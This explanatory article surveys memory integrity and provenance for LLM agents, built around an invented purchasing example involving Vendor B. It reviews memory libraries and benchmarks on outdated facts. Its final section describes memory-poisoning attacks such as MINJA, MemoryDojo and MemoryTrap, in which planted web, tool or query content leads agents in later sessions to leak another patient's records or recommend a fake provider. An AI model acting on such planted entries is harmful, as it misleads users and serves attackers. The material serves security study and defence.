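# Memory integrity and provenance for LLM agents, and what they leave unsolved for consistent decisions across sessions

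## How an agent carries a decision from one session to the next

An AI agent can keep notes from one working session to the next. A note's integrity concerns who wrote it and whether anyone has changed it since, while its provenance is the record of where its content came from. Both matter most when the note holds a decision, because the agent may act on it in a later session by spending money, changing software or rejecting a supplier. Most research on memory integrity and provenance dates from 2026 and has appeared as preprints, released before peer review.

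A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. An LLM agent connects such a model to tools, such as a search engine, a database or an ordering system, and runs it in a loop in which the model reads the situation and picks an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. Researchers have not settled which systems count as agents. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's phrase "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" beside a definition from Anthropic that stresses the model's control over its own processes and tools. Either definition fits the systems discussed here.

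An LLM by itself keeps nothing between calls. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how chat products create an appearance of continuity by putting the earlier conversation back into the context window (the text the model can read at one time) or by keeping a separate memory module. A session is one continuous run of an agent, after which the program discards the working context. Anything a later session needs has to come from a memory store, the database or set of files that holds what earlier sessions wrote. Each item in the store is called a memory entry.

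Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, write the arrangement as a formula:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t), \qquad m_t = \mathrm{Retrieve}(M, o_t)$$

At step $t$, the agent draws its action $a_t$ from a probability distribution $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's fixed parameters. The distribution depends on the standing instructions $I$, the current observation $o_t$ and the retrieved memory $m_t$. The whole memory store $M$ is used only by the retrieval function, so a decision that is in $M$ but not in $m_t$ has no influence on the action.

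An experiment in *Lessons from Luck* (2026) tests how one saved memory item affects a decision in a new session. A fresh session of the model receives a task, two tools, a log of past runs, the outcome of the previous run and the memory item, and has to name the tool it will call first. Depending on the version, the item is a lesson the model wrote from that outcome, a lesson written from the opposite outcome, an irrelevant fact, or a bare instruction to use the worse tool. Comparing the versions separates the effect of the item from that of the rest of the prompt.

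Commercial products use "memory" to mean several things. *Agent memory*, a developer guide from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), distinguishes checkpoints, which let an interrupted run resume, from stores, which hold facts and preferences for future work. A retry counter belongs in a checkpoint, but a decision about a supplier belongs in a store because it should still apply after the run ends.

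### Vendor B: an invented example

The following case is invented. A company's purchasing agent works through four sessions and shares one memory store among them.

- Session 1: the agent reads delivery report R1, which shows that 4 of Vendor B's last 10 orders arrived late. It decides not to order from Vendor B and saves the decision.
- Session 2: the agent comes across an outside web page that calls Vendor B the approved supplier, and saves a note of it.
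- Session 3: report R2 arrives and corrects the figure in R1. Only 1 order in 10 was late.
- Session 4: the agent must place an urgent order.

In session 4, R2 gives the agent a good reason to reconsider Vendor B. The web page does not, because an outside page cannot determine which vendors this company approves. Two runs of session 4 could therefore issue the same purchase order to Vendor B, one because of R2 and the other because of the web page, and an auditor who saw only the order could not tell them apart. R2 removes the objection to Vendor B but does not require the agent to buy from it, since another supplier may still be cheaper or faster.

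### The memory cycle

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao et al., 2026) divides the life of a memory entry into six phases: write, store, retrieve, execute, share and propagate, and forget and roll back. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) uses a longer list that adds steps such as validation between writing an entry and relying on it. Five steps are enough to follow a decision in a single agent with a single store: writing, consolidating, storing, retrieving and acting.

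Writing happens by several routes. A user may tell the agent to remember something, a background process may summarise the dialogue, or the agent may save what it has observed in its surroundings. In the example, the agent's own conclusion produces the entry of session 1, while an observation of a stranger's web page produces the entry of session 2. What the agent saves alongside the bare sentence decides how much a later session can check. Ding and colleagues model an entry as a record with eight fields, which for the session 1 decision could look like this:

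| Field | Content for the Vendor B decision |
|---|---|
| Value | Do not order from Vendor B |
| Authority | The company's purchasing policy lets the agent exclude late suppliers |
| Scope | Purchasing for this company only |
| Mutability | A newer decision may replace it; nobody may edit it in place |
| Provenance | Delivery report R1, read by the purchasing agent |
| Recoverability | Links to the orders that went to other vendors because of it |
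| Type | Policy |
| Timestamp | Session 1 |

Ding and colleagues observe that most memory systems represent only the value explicitly. In session 4, the agent would then find a prohibition with no mention of R1, and nothing would connect the correction in R2 to the sentence it undermines.

Consolidation is the step in which a model condenses raw material into a shorter entry. Developers need it because the memory store grows with every session while the context window does not. For example, the purchasing agent might condense its notes after session 3 and write: "Vendor B is an approved supplier; earlier delivery problems resolved." The first half of that line is based on the web page and the second on R2, but a reader of the summary can't tell which source supports which half. Laundering is the loss of an entry's untrusted origin through summary or repetition. Uncertainty can be lost too.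 Lin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which a user makes a claim in one session and the researchers test the agent in a new one. The stored notes sometimes expressed the claim more confidently than the user had, and when the researchers edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less.

Repeated consolidation makes this worse because each round works on the output of the previous one. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that models group the wrong episodes together and draw lessons that are too general, and that small errors compound as the store grows. In the clearest case, an agent became worse at the same problems its memories came from. Forbidding the model to rewrite entries in place recovered 6.8 points over the default. Hiding the existing store as well while the model wrote new entries raised the recovery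 to 26.8 points, which suggests that much of the damage came from the influence of earlier summaries on later ones.

Storage covers how the system indexes entries, how long it keeps them and which it drops. Old decisions tend to stay, so if a project replaces one decision with another, both versions can remain in a saved conversation, as AAIF points out, and the application or the model has to work out which one to follow. A store that overwrites the older version avoids this conflict but loses the history, including the reason for the change.

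Retrieval selects a few entries for the context window, commonly by how similar in meaning they are to the current request, and sometimes by keywords or links in a graph. A request for "a supplier for an urgent order" resembles the session 1 decision, the web page note and the R2 correction about equally, but similarity doesn't show which of them still holds. Luo and colleagues describe how outdated knowledge stays semantically relevant after it has stopped being true, and fails without any outward sign. Preferring the newest entry is not safe either, because in session 2 the newest entry about Vendor B is the web page note, which should not replace a considered decision just because it is newer.

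In the acting step, the retrieved entries enter the model's reasoning and a tool call follows. Ding and colleagues argue that the system should link each action to the records that justified it, so that anyone who discovers a bad record has a limited list of actions to repair. Researchers have studied this end of the cycle less. Of the 435 works coded in the same survey, 269 touch on retrieval and 200 on writing, compared with 87 on validation and 27 on rollback, which means reversing what a bad entry caused. The survey maps a defined scope rather than the full literature, so these proportions are only indicative.

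### What integrity and provenance establish

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *data integrity* as the property that nobody has altered data without authorisation since it was created, transmitted or stored. Its broader entry for *integrity* adds authenticity and non-repudiation (a writer cannot later deny having written the data). Lin and colleagues extend integrity to require that every transformation preserve the information and authority on which a later decision may rely, so even an authorised summariser can violate it by turning a tentative claim into an apparent fact. The following sections use *integrity* more narrowly, to mean that a permitted party wrote the entry and nobody has altered it since. They treat the summariser's error as a failure of provenance.

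The standard reference on provenance is *PROV-DM*, a data model from the World Wide Web Consortium. It defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which others can use to judge its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. The provenance of a memory entry includes where it came from, who wrote it and when. If a system also records which entries it produced from which others, those records form a derivation graph.

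Neither property makes an entry true. The session 1 entry is authentic because the agent had permission to write it and nobody has changed it since. A cryptographic signature on it would still verify in session 4. Yet the figure of 4 in 10 was wrong from the start, because R1 was wrong. A well-sourced entry can also go out of date. The entry "Vendor C charges 40 euros a unit, from its price list of 3 March" could have its writer and document correctly named, but be outdated because Vendor C issued a new list in June. Provenance helps here only if someone follows the reference and checks whether the source is still current.

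### What counts as consistent

*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research from 2019 to 2025 and finds no commonly agreed definition of consistency. Some researchers test logical consistency, for example whether a model that accepts a statement also rejects its negation. Others test whether a model gives the same answer to two wordings of one question, whether a summary agrees with its source, or whether moral judgements stay compatible across scenarios. For agents with memory, four uses of the word are especially easy to confuse.

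One is repeatability, meaning whether an agent behaves the same way when it runs several times under identical conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure it for outcomes, for the sequence of actions and for cost. A task that the agent completes in a share $p$ of its runs scores $(2p - 1)^2$ for outcome consistency, and the agent's overall outcome score is the average over all tasks. A task it completes in half its runs scores 0, one it completes in nine runs out of ten scores 0.64, and one it always fails scores 1, the same as one it always completes. The score is meant to be independent of accuracy, so in the Vendor B case an agent that follows the web page in every run of session 4 is perfectly repeatable.

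The word can also mean that stored facts don't contradict each other. "4 late in 10" and "1 late in 10" cannot both be the current figure for the same deliveries, so a well-maintained store would mark one of them as replaced. But if the agent had deleted R2 instead of R1, the store would hold the wrong figure even though no contradiction remained.

*NeuroState-Bench* (Jia, 2026) tests whether an agent keeps its commitments, meaning the constraints, sources and updates that a task depends on, using side questions as well as a score for the final answer. In one task, a dispatcher must pick a courier who has both a verified badge and relay approval, while a later note hints at a temporary exception for someone else. A small model with a memory set-up named the right courier but answered none of the side questions correctly. When Jia ranked 32 agent configurations by kept commitments instead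 of task success, 31 changed rank. The benchmark shows that an agent can give a correct answer despite losing a commitment, but because it puts each task into one prompt, it doesn't measure how often this happens between sessions.

A database transaction is a group of changes that takes effect as a whole or not at all. It is consistent if it leaves the data in a state that satisfies the declared rules. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) adapts this idea to agents as "semantic consistency", which requires the outcome of a transaction to satisfy the task's objectives, its constraints and the available evidence, even if the reasoning differs between runs. This comes close to what the Vendor B case requires, because it refers to evidence, but it sets no condition on how the outcome relates to a decision from an earlier session.

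From here on, decision consistency means that a later session follows an earlier decision or departs from it, in either case for a recorded reason that holds now. This is a working definition, not a standard one. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* uses the same term for coherence between the turns of a conversation. Under the definition used here, an agent that refuses Vendor B in session 4 because of R1 is not consistent, even though it repeats the earlier decision, because R1 no longer holds. The reason must be recorded so that the next session can tell why two choices conflict. The requirement that it hold now reflects the central design demand of *MoM* (2026), which proposes memory that tracks the status of its own contents because a long-running agent needs to know what currently holds, along with its provenance and status.

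### Six tests for a carried decision

The definition yields six tests, each of which an agent can fail while passing others.

| Test | What passing requires in session 4 |
|---|---|
| The agent finds the decision again | Retrieval returns the session 1 decision for a request about an urgent order |
| The entry is authentic | A permitted party wrote it and nobody has altered it since |
| Its origin survives summarising | R1, R2 and the outside web page remain distinguishable as sources |
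| Its premises still hold | The system notices that R2 has replaced R1 and reopens the decision |
| The agent uses it when choosing | The decision and its current status affect which vendor gets the order |
| The choice is stable across repeated runs and models | A rerun, or a replacement model, reaches the same choice from the same entries |

A premise here is a fact on which a decision rests. Checking premises depends on having a record of where they came from. If a summary has dropped the reference to R1, the system has no reason to revisit the Vendor B decision when R2 arrives. Authenticity does not help with this, since a signature on the summary would confirm who wrote it but not what went into it.

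An agent can also find a past decision in memory without acting on it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) feeds a user's preference into an agent's memory over several sessions, at three levels of strength, then tests separately whether the agent knows the preference and whether it acts on it. A purchasing agent could answer "Why did we stop ordering from Vendor B?" correctly and still send the urgent order to whichever supplier appears first in the catalogue. Asking the agent for its reasons is not a reliable check, because a model can cite R2 in its explanation even when the web page determined its choice. A better check is to remove the web page note from the store, run session 4 again and see whether the order changes.

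One such comparison is not enough, because an LLM samples its actions from a probability distribution and may choose differently on the next run even if the store hasn't changed. The tester has to run session 4 many times with the note and many times without it, and repeat both sets when the company replaces the model. Both the choice and its grounds should stay the same across those runs. If the agent placed ten orders with Vendor B, five based on R2 and five on the web page, its choices would look stable in the purchasing records, but half of them would be wrong.

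## Mem0 and Graphiti: stores that extract, update and retrieve facts

The facts an agent can retrieve in session 4 depend on what its memory software wrote, replaced or discarded in the first three sessions. Mem0 and Graphiti are libraries that handle these updates automatically. Mem0 stores short sentences and uses a language model to determine whether a new one should replace an old one. Graphiti, the open-source engine behind the memory service Zep, stores facts as links in a graph and records when each one stopped being valid.

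Mem0 and Graphiti belong to a line of designs that let the agent manage its own memory. In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) credit MemGPT with the idea of treating the context window like a computer's working memory and moving text between it and outside storage as the task requires. A-MEM stores memories as small notes that link to related notes, following the Zettelkasten card-index method. Mem0 and Graphiti also keep a store that changes as the agent works, and both have an explicit step for handling a new fact that conflicts with an old one.

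### How Mem0 writes a fact

Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, divide the work into extraction and update. Extraction starts when a new pair of messages arrives, typically one from the user and the assistant's reply. The software then assembles a prompt:

$$P = (S, \{m_{t-m}, \dots, m_{t-2}\}, m_{t-1}, m_t)$$

Here $S$ is a summary of the whole conversation, which a background process refreshes periodically. The set in braces holds recent messages (the experiments used ten), and $m_{t-1}$ and $m_t$ are the new pair. A language model reads $P$ and extracts a list of candidate facts from the new pair only. It uses the summary and earlier messages as context, for instance to work out which supplier "they" refers to.

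In the update phase, the software looks up the ten stored entries most similar to each candidate. It compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The model then sees the candidate beside those ten entries and chooses one of four operations:

- ADD creates a new entry if no existing entry means the same thing.
- UPDATE adds complementary information to an existing entry.
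- DELETE removes an entry that the new fact contradicts.
- NOOP leaves the store as it is.

The model can only correct entries that the search returns, so a conflicting entry outside the ten results stays in the store. The model also chooses by comparing meanings, and the procedure doesn't check whether the source of the new fact has the authority to overturn the old one.

Chhikara and colleagues tested Mem0 on LOCOMO, a set of ten long conversations with about 200 questions each. They report that Mem0's answers, judged by another language model, scored 26% higher in relative terms than those of OpenAI's memory. The questions are about what two people told each other about their lives, so the scores don't show whether a decision would survive a later remark that contradicts it.

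The same paper describes a variant that stores facts as a graph. Each entity, such as a person or a company, is a node, and each relationship is an edge between two nodes. When new information conflicts with an existing edge, a model can mark that edge as invalid instead of removing it, so the history remains available.

### How Graphiti dates its facts

Graphiti works on the same principle. According to *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026), a model extracts entities and relationships from each incoming statement and saves each relationship as an edge. If a later statement contradicts an edge, the system keeps the edge and fills in its `invalid_at` field. Vendor C's March price of 40 euros would stay in the graph after the June price list arrived, marked as no longer valid.

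Zep's design is bi-temporal, a database term meaning that it stores both when a fact was true in the world and when the system recorded it. For example, R2 reaches the purchasing agent in session 3, but the figure it corrects was already wrong in session 1. A store with both times can show that the agent had the wrong figure on record until session 3, even though the correct figure was true all along.

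In Murshed's tests of simplified designs, a store that kept old versions of facts and marked them as invalid held 995 entries, compared with 467 for one that overwrote them. The two were equally accurate as long as the software could reliably tell which statements were about the same fact. When the software wrongly merged two facts, only the store that kept old versions could recover the lost one.

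### Why similarity search returns old values

Suppose an agent has stored "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and later "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies", and someone asks which team he rides for now. Because the question names the rider but not the team, both statements match it about equally well, and neither contains anything about its age that a similarity score could reflect.

Murshed uses a small vector model to study this under controlled conditions. Leaving out its random noise, the embedding of version $i$ of a fact is

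$$x_i = \frac{k + g\,v_i}{\lVert k + g\,v_i \rVert}$$

where $k$ is a direction that stands for the entity, $v_i$ a direction that stands for the value, and $g$ the weight of the value in the embedding. A question that names only the entity has the embedding $k$. If all these directions have length 1 and each $v_i$ is at right angles to $k$, the cosine similarity between the question and any version is $1/\sqrt{1+g^2}$. Old and new versions tie exactly. In real text the angles vary a little, so one version comes out ahead, but for reasons that have nothing to do with its age.

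To measure how often this happens, Murshed built StaleBench, which is distinct from the STALE benchmark. Its facts come from TempLAMA, a dataset that uses Wikidata to identify the years in which each fact was valid. Of 5,839 facts, Murshed kept the 892 that had exactly one value in every year from 2010 to 2020 and changed at least once. They cover nine relations, including sports teams, employers and heads of government. The benchmark gives a memory system statements of these facts in chronological order, then asks for the current value of each fact. The correct answers come from Wikidata's dates, so the systems being tested cannot influence them.

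On the 468 facts reserved for testing, plain similarity search returned an outdated value first for 53.0% of the questions and the current value first for 46.4%. The outdated values were left over from ordinary changes in the facts, without any tampering with the store.

Sorting the two best matches by date raised the share of current values in first place to 0.925. Murshed also tested whether sorting improved answers, by giving the top five results, without dates, to two language models. With the sorted results, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B fell from 0.558 to 0.329, while that of GLM-4.6 rose only from 0.611 to 0.677. The prompt still contained the outdated statements, below the current one.

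Comparing two retrieval methods isolates the effect of returning older versions of a statement. Both methods ranked the same statement first for all 468 questions, but one also returned the older versions further down. Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy was 0.983 without the older versions and 0.327 with them. When the prompt showed the year of each statement, accuracy was 0.983 in both cases. A trustworthy date on each entry is therefore a simple form of provenance that can greatly improve accuracy when older versions are retrieved.

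A store can also avoid the conflict by overwriting, if it recognises that two statements are versions of one fact, but this becomes difficult when names vary. One method overwrites the existing entry whose embedding is nearest to the new statement's, if the two are close enough. Its accuracy dropped from 0.859 to 0.513 when later statements used short forms such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". A purchasing agent would have the same problem if one report used Vendor B's full legal name and the next used an abbreviation.

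Overwriting also assumes that the last statement to arrive is the current one. When Murshed made the outdated statement arrive last for half of the facts, one method's score fell from 0.972 to 0.486. For those facts, the store then held only the outdated version, with no newer one to compare it against. The same could happen when an agent reads an old web page.

StaleBench doesn't cover corrections, where a new statement shows that an earlier one was never true, because all its facts were true when the store received them. R1 was wrong from the start, so the 0.530 figure can't be used as an estimate for the Vendor B case, although the tie between old and new values arises in the same way.

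### What the deployed systems returned

Murshed also ran Mem0, Graphiti and a third library, LangMem, on 150 of the test facts. Qwen2.5 14B made the memory decisions and answered the questions from each system's top five results, without dates.

| Set-up | Current value ranked first | Old and current values both in the top five | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity search | 0.460 | 0.973 | 0.573 |
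| Mem0, release 2.0.11 | 0.480 | 0.947 | 0.627 |
| Mem0, release 0.1.118 | 0.573 | 0.593 | 0.720 |
| Graphiti, default search | 0.347 | 0.947 | 0.593 |
| Graphiti, valid facts ranked first | 0.833 | 0.120 | 0.893 |
| LangMem | 0.773 | 0.173 | 0.833 |
| Overwriting with perfect recognition of the same fact | 0.987 | 0.007 | 1.000 |

In Mem0 release 0.1.118, the function that adds a memory follows the procedure from the 2025 paper and chooses between the four operations. In release 2.0.11, the same function only adds entries, and a developer has to call a separate function to update one, so the newer release builds a different kind of store from the one the paper describes. From the same 329 statements, the older release made 149 updates and 31 deletions and ended with 238 entries, while the newer one made no updates and ended with 857.

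The update step was unreliable even where it ran. For 84 of the 150 questions, the older release returned an entry marked as updated whose text still gave the old value. GLM-4.6, a stronger model, did rewrite the text, and the current value then came first for 79.3% of the questions. Murshed got this result only after replacing Mem0's standard prompt for extracting facts about the user. GLM-4.6 had followed that prompt literally and extracted nothing from 307 of the 329 statements, because they were about other people and organisations. It could skip a delivery report on a supplier for the same reason.

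Graphiti, by contrast, recorded most of the changes but ignored them in its default search. It marked 157 edges as invalid for 179 replacements in the data. For 96 of the 150 questions, the search ranked an invalid edge above a valid one, so Graphiti did worse than plain similarity search at putting the current value first. When Murshed moved the valid edges to the top of the same results, the score rose from 0.347 to 0.833 without any more model calls. Graphiti has a filter for invalid edges, but developers have to know to turn it on. A better model would not have solved the problem, since replacing Qwen2.5 14B with GLM-4.6 left the default score at 0.347.

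LangMem updates entries in place and did well with the smaller model. With GLM-4.6 it tended to write the whole history of a fact into one entry, and the share of correct answers fell from 0.833 to 0.613.

The test is small, with 150 facts in templated English sentences and one model answering the questions, so differences of a few points between the systems mean little. But the gap between Graphiti's two ways of reading the same graph is too wide to dismiss for those reasons.

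### How an entry changes with no attacker present

The statements in StaleBench are short and factual. Agents also write notes about opinions, plans and choices, where the wording matters more. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran 1,600 tasks on sixteen models and two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each task, a user makes a questionable claim in a five-turn chat, then asks three questions in a new chat. Only the agent's own notes carry over between the two.

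In 38.8% of runs, the agent's note turned the claim into a settled preference, a background fact or a procedure for future use, which Mao and colleagues call status promotion. In 25.0% of runs, the note dropped the attribution, so "the user said X" became "X". A language model assigned these labels. The researchers compared its scores for the later answers with human labels on 50 tasks, but did not check its promotion or attribution labels this way, so the two percentages are less certain.

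Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved it and in 35.6% when it had not. Saving may not explain the whole gap, since a model that finds a claim convincing may be more likely both to save it and to repeat it. Comparing runs of the same task reduces the gap from 32.5 to 28.4 percentage points. An intervention also suggests that the saved notes themselves affect later answers. A strong instruction against saving, tested on the model MiniMax-M3 in Hermes-Agent, cut the share of runs with a saved claim from 22.8% to 14.2%, and reliance on the claim fell from 35.3% to 29.3%.

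An agent can also apply a saved claim outside the situation it came from. In one task, a user insists that discarding belongings is never right and favours a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent saves this as the user's preference. In the next chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client and doesn't mention the method, yet the agent tells the client to catalogue every item under it. Mao and colleagues measured this broadening in the later answers, not in the notes. When the new questions came from a different domain, the answers relied on the claim in 43.4% of runs with a saved note and 17.8% without one. A purchasing agent could make the same mistake by leaving Vendor B out of a market survey because of a note that concerned only its own orders.

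Each further round of summarising gives the wording another chance to shift. Lam and colleagues illustrate this with a user who says "I like mild spicy food". One summary turns it into "likes spicy food", a later one into "loves very spicy food", and the agent ends up recommending ghost pepper wings. They define the drift after $T$ updates as

$$\delta(M_T, K_{\text{true}}) = 1 - \mathrm{sim}\big(E(M_T), E(K_{\text{true}})\big)$$

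where $E$ produces an embedding, $M_T$ is the current memory, $K_{\text{true}}$ is what the memory ought to contain, and sim is cosine similarity. If each round adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, the total after $T$ rounds can reach $T\epsilon$. Their proposed remedy is to keep an unalterable log of the original observations and to correct the memory against it every $N$ rounds. The error then stays near $N\epsilon$, plus whatever the correction itself leaves behind. Over 100 rounds with a correction every 10, the bound falls from $100\epsilon$ to about $10\epsilon$.

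This theoretical result assumes the correction works. Lam and colleagues ran no experiment, and the spicy food case is an illustration. Their measure could also miss the errors that matter most for decisions, because "order from Vendor B" and "do not order from Vendor B" share nearly all their words and may have similar embeddings. Correcting a summary against R1 would only restore the wrong delivery figure.

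Lam and colleagues also propose a check that rejects any new entry that contradicts a protected set of core facts. They acknowledge that it could block legitimate changes, such as a user's new address. If the purchasing agent had protected the figure from R1, the check would have rejected R2.

### Vendor B after extraction

Suppose that in session 1 the agent writes: "Report R1 shows that 4 of Vendor B's last 10 orders arrived late, so I will not order from Vendor B." An extraction model could reasonably condense this into any of the following lines.

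| Stored line | Decision | Reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company does not order from Vendor B | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| 4 of Vendor B's last 10 orders arrived late | Lost | Kept | Lost |
| The company avoids Vendor B because of late deliveries | Kept | Kept without the figure | Lost |
| The company avoids Vendor B because R1 shows 4 late orders in 10 | Kept | Kept | Kept as a word in the text |

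Even the last line mentions "R1" only as text, so the software has no link to follow. A graph can store the exclusion and its dates on an edge from the company to Vendor B, and the delivery figure on another edge. Linking both edges to R1 would identify their source, but it would not record that the exclusion depends on the figure.

Suppose the store holds the first two lines as separate entries. If the software only adds entries, as Mem0 2.0.11 did in Murshed's test, by session 4 the store contains the exclusion, both delivery figures and the web page's claim that Vendor B is approved. A search for the urgent request may return any of them first. The request is harder than the questions in StaleBench, which always name their subject in full, because it names no vendor.

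If the software chooses between the four operations, the company's decision could be lost in session 2. "Vendor B is the approved supplier" contradicts "The company does not order from Vendor B", and DELETE is the operation for contradictions. A model that applies it erases the company's decision because of an outside web page. In session 4, the agent then retrieves an approval, and the store holds nothing that contradicts it.

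If the exclusion survives session 2, the opposite error follows in session 3. R2's figure correctly replaces R1's, but the exclusion stays because "1 of 10 orders arrived late" does not contradict "The company does not order from Vendor B". The agent then follows the exclusion in session 4, even though the reason for it is gone. To prevent this, the store would need to record which entries depend on which others, as the systems PACMI and Tether do.

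In Graphiti, R2 should end the validity of the old delivery figure, though the default search may still rank that figure above the new one. The web page could end the validity of the exclusion in the same way. The old edge would remain in the graph, so an auditor could later see that the company had excluded Vendor B and when that changed. But the end date would look the same whether it came from the purchasing manager or a stranger's website.

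## Memory poisoning: planted entries that change later decisions

The web page that called Vendor B the approved supplier may have been an honest mistake. If someone wrote it so that purchasing agents would save the claim and act on it later, the agent's note from session 2 is memory poisoning. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) defines this as an attacker writing information into an agent's memory that the agent later treats as authoritative when deciding what to authorise. In its example, a help desk agent reads a false claim that a user is an administrator, saves it, and trusts that user's requests more in a later session.

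In prompt injection, the older and better-known attack, someone places instructions in text that the agent reads, such as an email. The instructions work only while they are in the context window, so the attack normally ends with the session. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that memory poisoning needs only one successful write. The agent then reads the planted content as part of its own memory, possibly weeks later and in a task the attacker knows nothing about.

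A planted entry changes a decision only if the agent saves it, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. Published success rates measure different steps, so they are not directly comparable.

### MINJA: an attacker who can only ask questions

The best-known test of such an attack is MINJA, from *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The attacker is an ordinary user who can send queries and read the replies but cannot edit the memory store or other users' queries. All users share one store, and the agent retrieves similar past queries from it as examples for new ones. The attacker wants the agent to answer another user's question about one thing as if it were about something else. For example, a hospital's agent asked about one patient would return another patient's records.

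Dong and colleagues tested the attack in six set-ups: two health-record datasets with GPT-4, and a shopping agent and an exam-question agent, each with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's queries led the agent to produce the intended false reasoning (injection success), and the rate exceeded 95% in every set-up. The agent then used that reasoning to answer an average of 76.8% of other users' later queries (attack success). This rate ranged from 57.0% on one health-record dataset to 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o, and only three of the six set-ups passed 70%. The health-record and shopping agents handled unrelated queries almost as well as before, so their users would have had little reason to suspect anything.

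The test conditions favoured the attacker because the memory stores began empty or with four records, and none of the ordinary queries that followed concerned the patient or product under attack. When Dong and colleagues increased those ordinary queries from 25 to 100, attack success on the health-record dataset MIMIC-III fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. It stayed above 80% on the other health-record dataset and in the shopping task.

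Sunil, Sinha and colleagues re-examined MINJA on a health-record agent in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026). They used one pair of patients and 50 versions of the attack, and varied what the memory store held at the start, how many queries the attacker sent and how many entries the agent retrieved.

| Store at the start | Entries retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
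|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 52.94% |
| Six legitimate entries | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six legitimate entries | 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| Six legitimate entries | 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

Two of the six legitimate entries concerned the targeted patient. With GPT-4o-mini, they cut injection success from 100% to 26.67%. Llama still accepted nearly all the planted content but did not use it in its answers. Raising the attacker's queries from two to four made no significant difference. Retrieving more entries helped the attacker, because planted entries that had ranked too low to be retrieved now reached the context window.

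Sunil and colleagues argue that a working hospital system, with far more records, would be even harder to poison, but six entries and one pair of patients are too few to show that. Their agent also retrieved entries by counting differences in spelling, while Dong and colleagues' agents compared meanings. The two studies suggest that the size of the store matters less than whether it already holds legitimate entries on the same subject. In the purchasing agent's store, the web page note would have to compete with the session 1 decision for retrieval, whereas a planted note about a supplier the company had never used would have no legitimate entry to compete with.

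### What different stores do with the same planted content

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) traced planted content through five memory systems, including Mem0, Graphiti and A-MEM. The attacker controlled one tool result in one session and did nothing afterwards. An agent running GPT-5.6-Luna then carried out the attacker's aim in 7.8% of later office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with Graphiti, 7.9% with Mem0 and 21.0% with A-MEM.

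Mem0 and Graphiti reached similar figures for different reasons. Mem0 stored the planted content in only 60.75% of runs, probably because its extraction model left it out of the rest. Graphiti stored it in 98.39% of runs but returned it for only a third of later tasks. In one banking run, the researchers found the full text in Graphiti's store, but the search returned short facts that omitted it. This protection is accidental, and the same search could also omit the reason for a legitimate decision. When the researchers tuned the planted content to each memory system, the figure rose to 21.0% for Mem0 and 44.0% for A-MEM, but only to 9.3% for Graphiti.

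The attack was weaker in all five systems when the memory store already held about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation. Low rates per task can still add up over a long run. With a system called Memora, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 5.3% of later tasks, but it did so at least once in 45% of runs.

Planted content also multiplied. An agent that acts on a planted entry may save a record of what it did, and a later session can retrieve both. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such entries make an instruction look like an established requirement or precedent. This is especially dangerous for an agent that tries to respect its earlier decisions. If the agent had ordered from Vendor B twice because of the web page, the company's own purchase history would seem to justify a third order.

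### Useful memory and exploitable memory

Dash and colleagues compared the agent frameworks Hermes and OpenClaw, both running GPT-OSS-120B. The attacker could only place content in documents, web pages or messages that the agent would read. Hermes saved the planted content in 66.67% of cases and OpenClaw in 34.25%. Among the saved entries, 64.70% influenced a later session in Hermes and 17.40% in OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging gives an end-to-end success rate of about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw.

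Hermes has a broader policy than OpenClaw on what to save, and it puts its saved memory into the model's instructions at the start of every session. OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the model calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues conclude that the choices that help an agent with long tasks also make it easier to poison. They measured how easily the agents could be poisoned, but did not compare how well the two completed long tasks. Retrieving memory only through a search tool also has a drawback. If the purchasing agent's model never calls the tool in session 4, the agent will miss both the web page note and the company's own decision.

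### Evidence from products

The MemoryTrap attack was demonstrated on Claude Code, a commercial coding agent. In Help Net Security's interview *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco security researcher Idan Habler describes how he and his colleagues compromised the agent's persistent memory and other instruction sources it trusted. A single poisoned entry could spread between sessions, users and subagents, which are helper agents that take over part of a task. Cisco has disclosed the method, and the weakness has a fix. The interview doesn't include a success rate, so it doesn't show how reliably the attack worked.

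IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes another demonstration, similar to the Vendor B case. The security company Forcepoint got a travel assistant to save a false claim from a web page, and the assistant later recommended the fake provider named on that page.

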